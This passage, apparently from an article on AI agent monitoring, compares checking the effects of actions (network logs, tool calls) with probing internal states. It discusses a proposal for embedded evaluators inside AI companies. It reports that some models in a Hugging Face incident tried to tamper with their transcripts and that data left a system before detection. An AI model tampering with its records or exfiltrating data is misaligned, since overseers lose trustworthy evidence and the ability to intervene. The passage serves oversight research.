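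A monitor can also check the effects of an agent's actions without trusting the agent's account of them. The Institute's first clue was network traffic, which exists whether or not the agent mentions it. A network log is most useful if the agent under suspicion can't alter it. The same is true of agents' own records. According to Goodfire, some models in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with their transcripts. Dubey's two simple checks, which did better than the trained monitor, also relied only on tool calls and results.

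But behavioral evidence often arrives late. The Institute noticed the data after it had left the system, and a company that discovers a stolen file this late cannot get it back. Probing the agent's internal states or reading its reasoning gives a monitor at least a chance to intervene before the agent acts. The case for monitoring behavior alone is therefore strongest when someone can hold an action for review, as with a proposed code change or a payment, and weakest when the action takes effect immediately.

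Outsiders also have to take a developer's word for how well its internal monitors work. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes placing independent evaluators inside AI companies to test specific claims, including that the monitors cover every internal use of the models, would detect a rogue deployment, and can themselves be trusted. Apollo Research, the evaluation organization behind the proposal, has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. Such evaluators could have asked whether Anthropic's first search covered every transcript with internet access. But they would not tell the maintainer of a small software project anything more about the agent that has just submitted a change.
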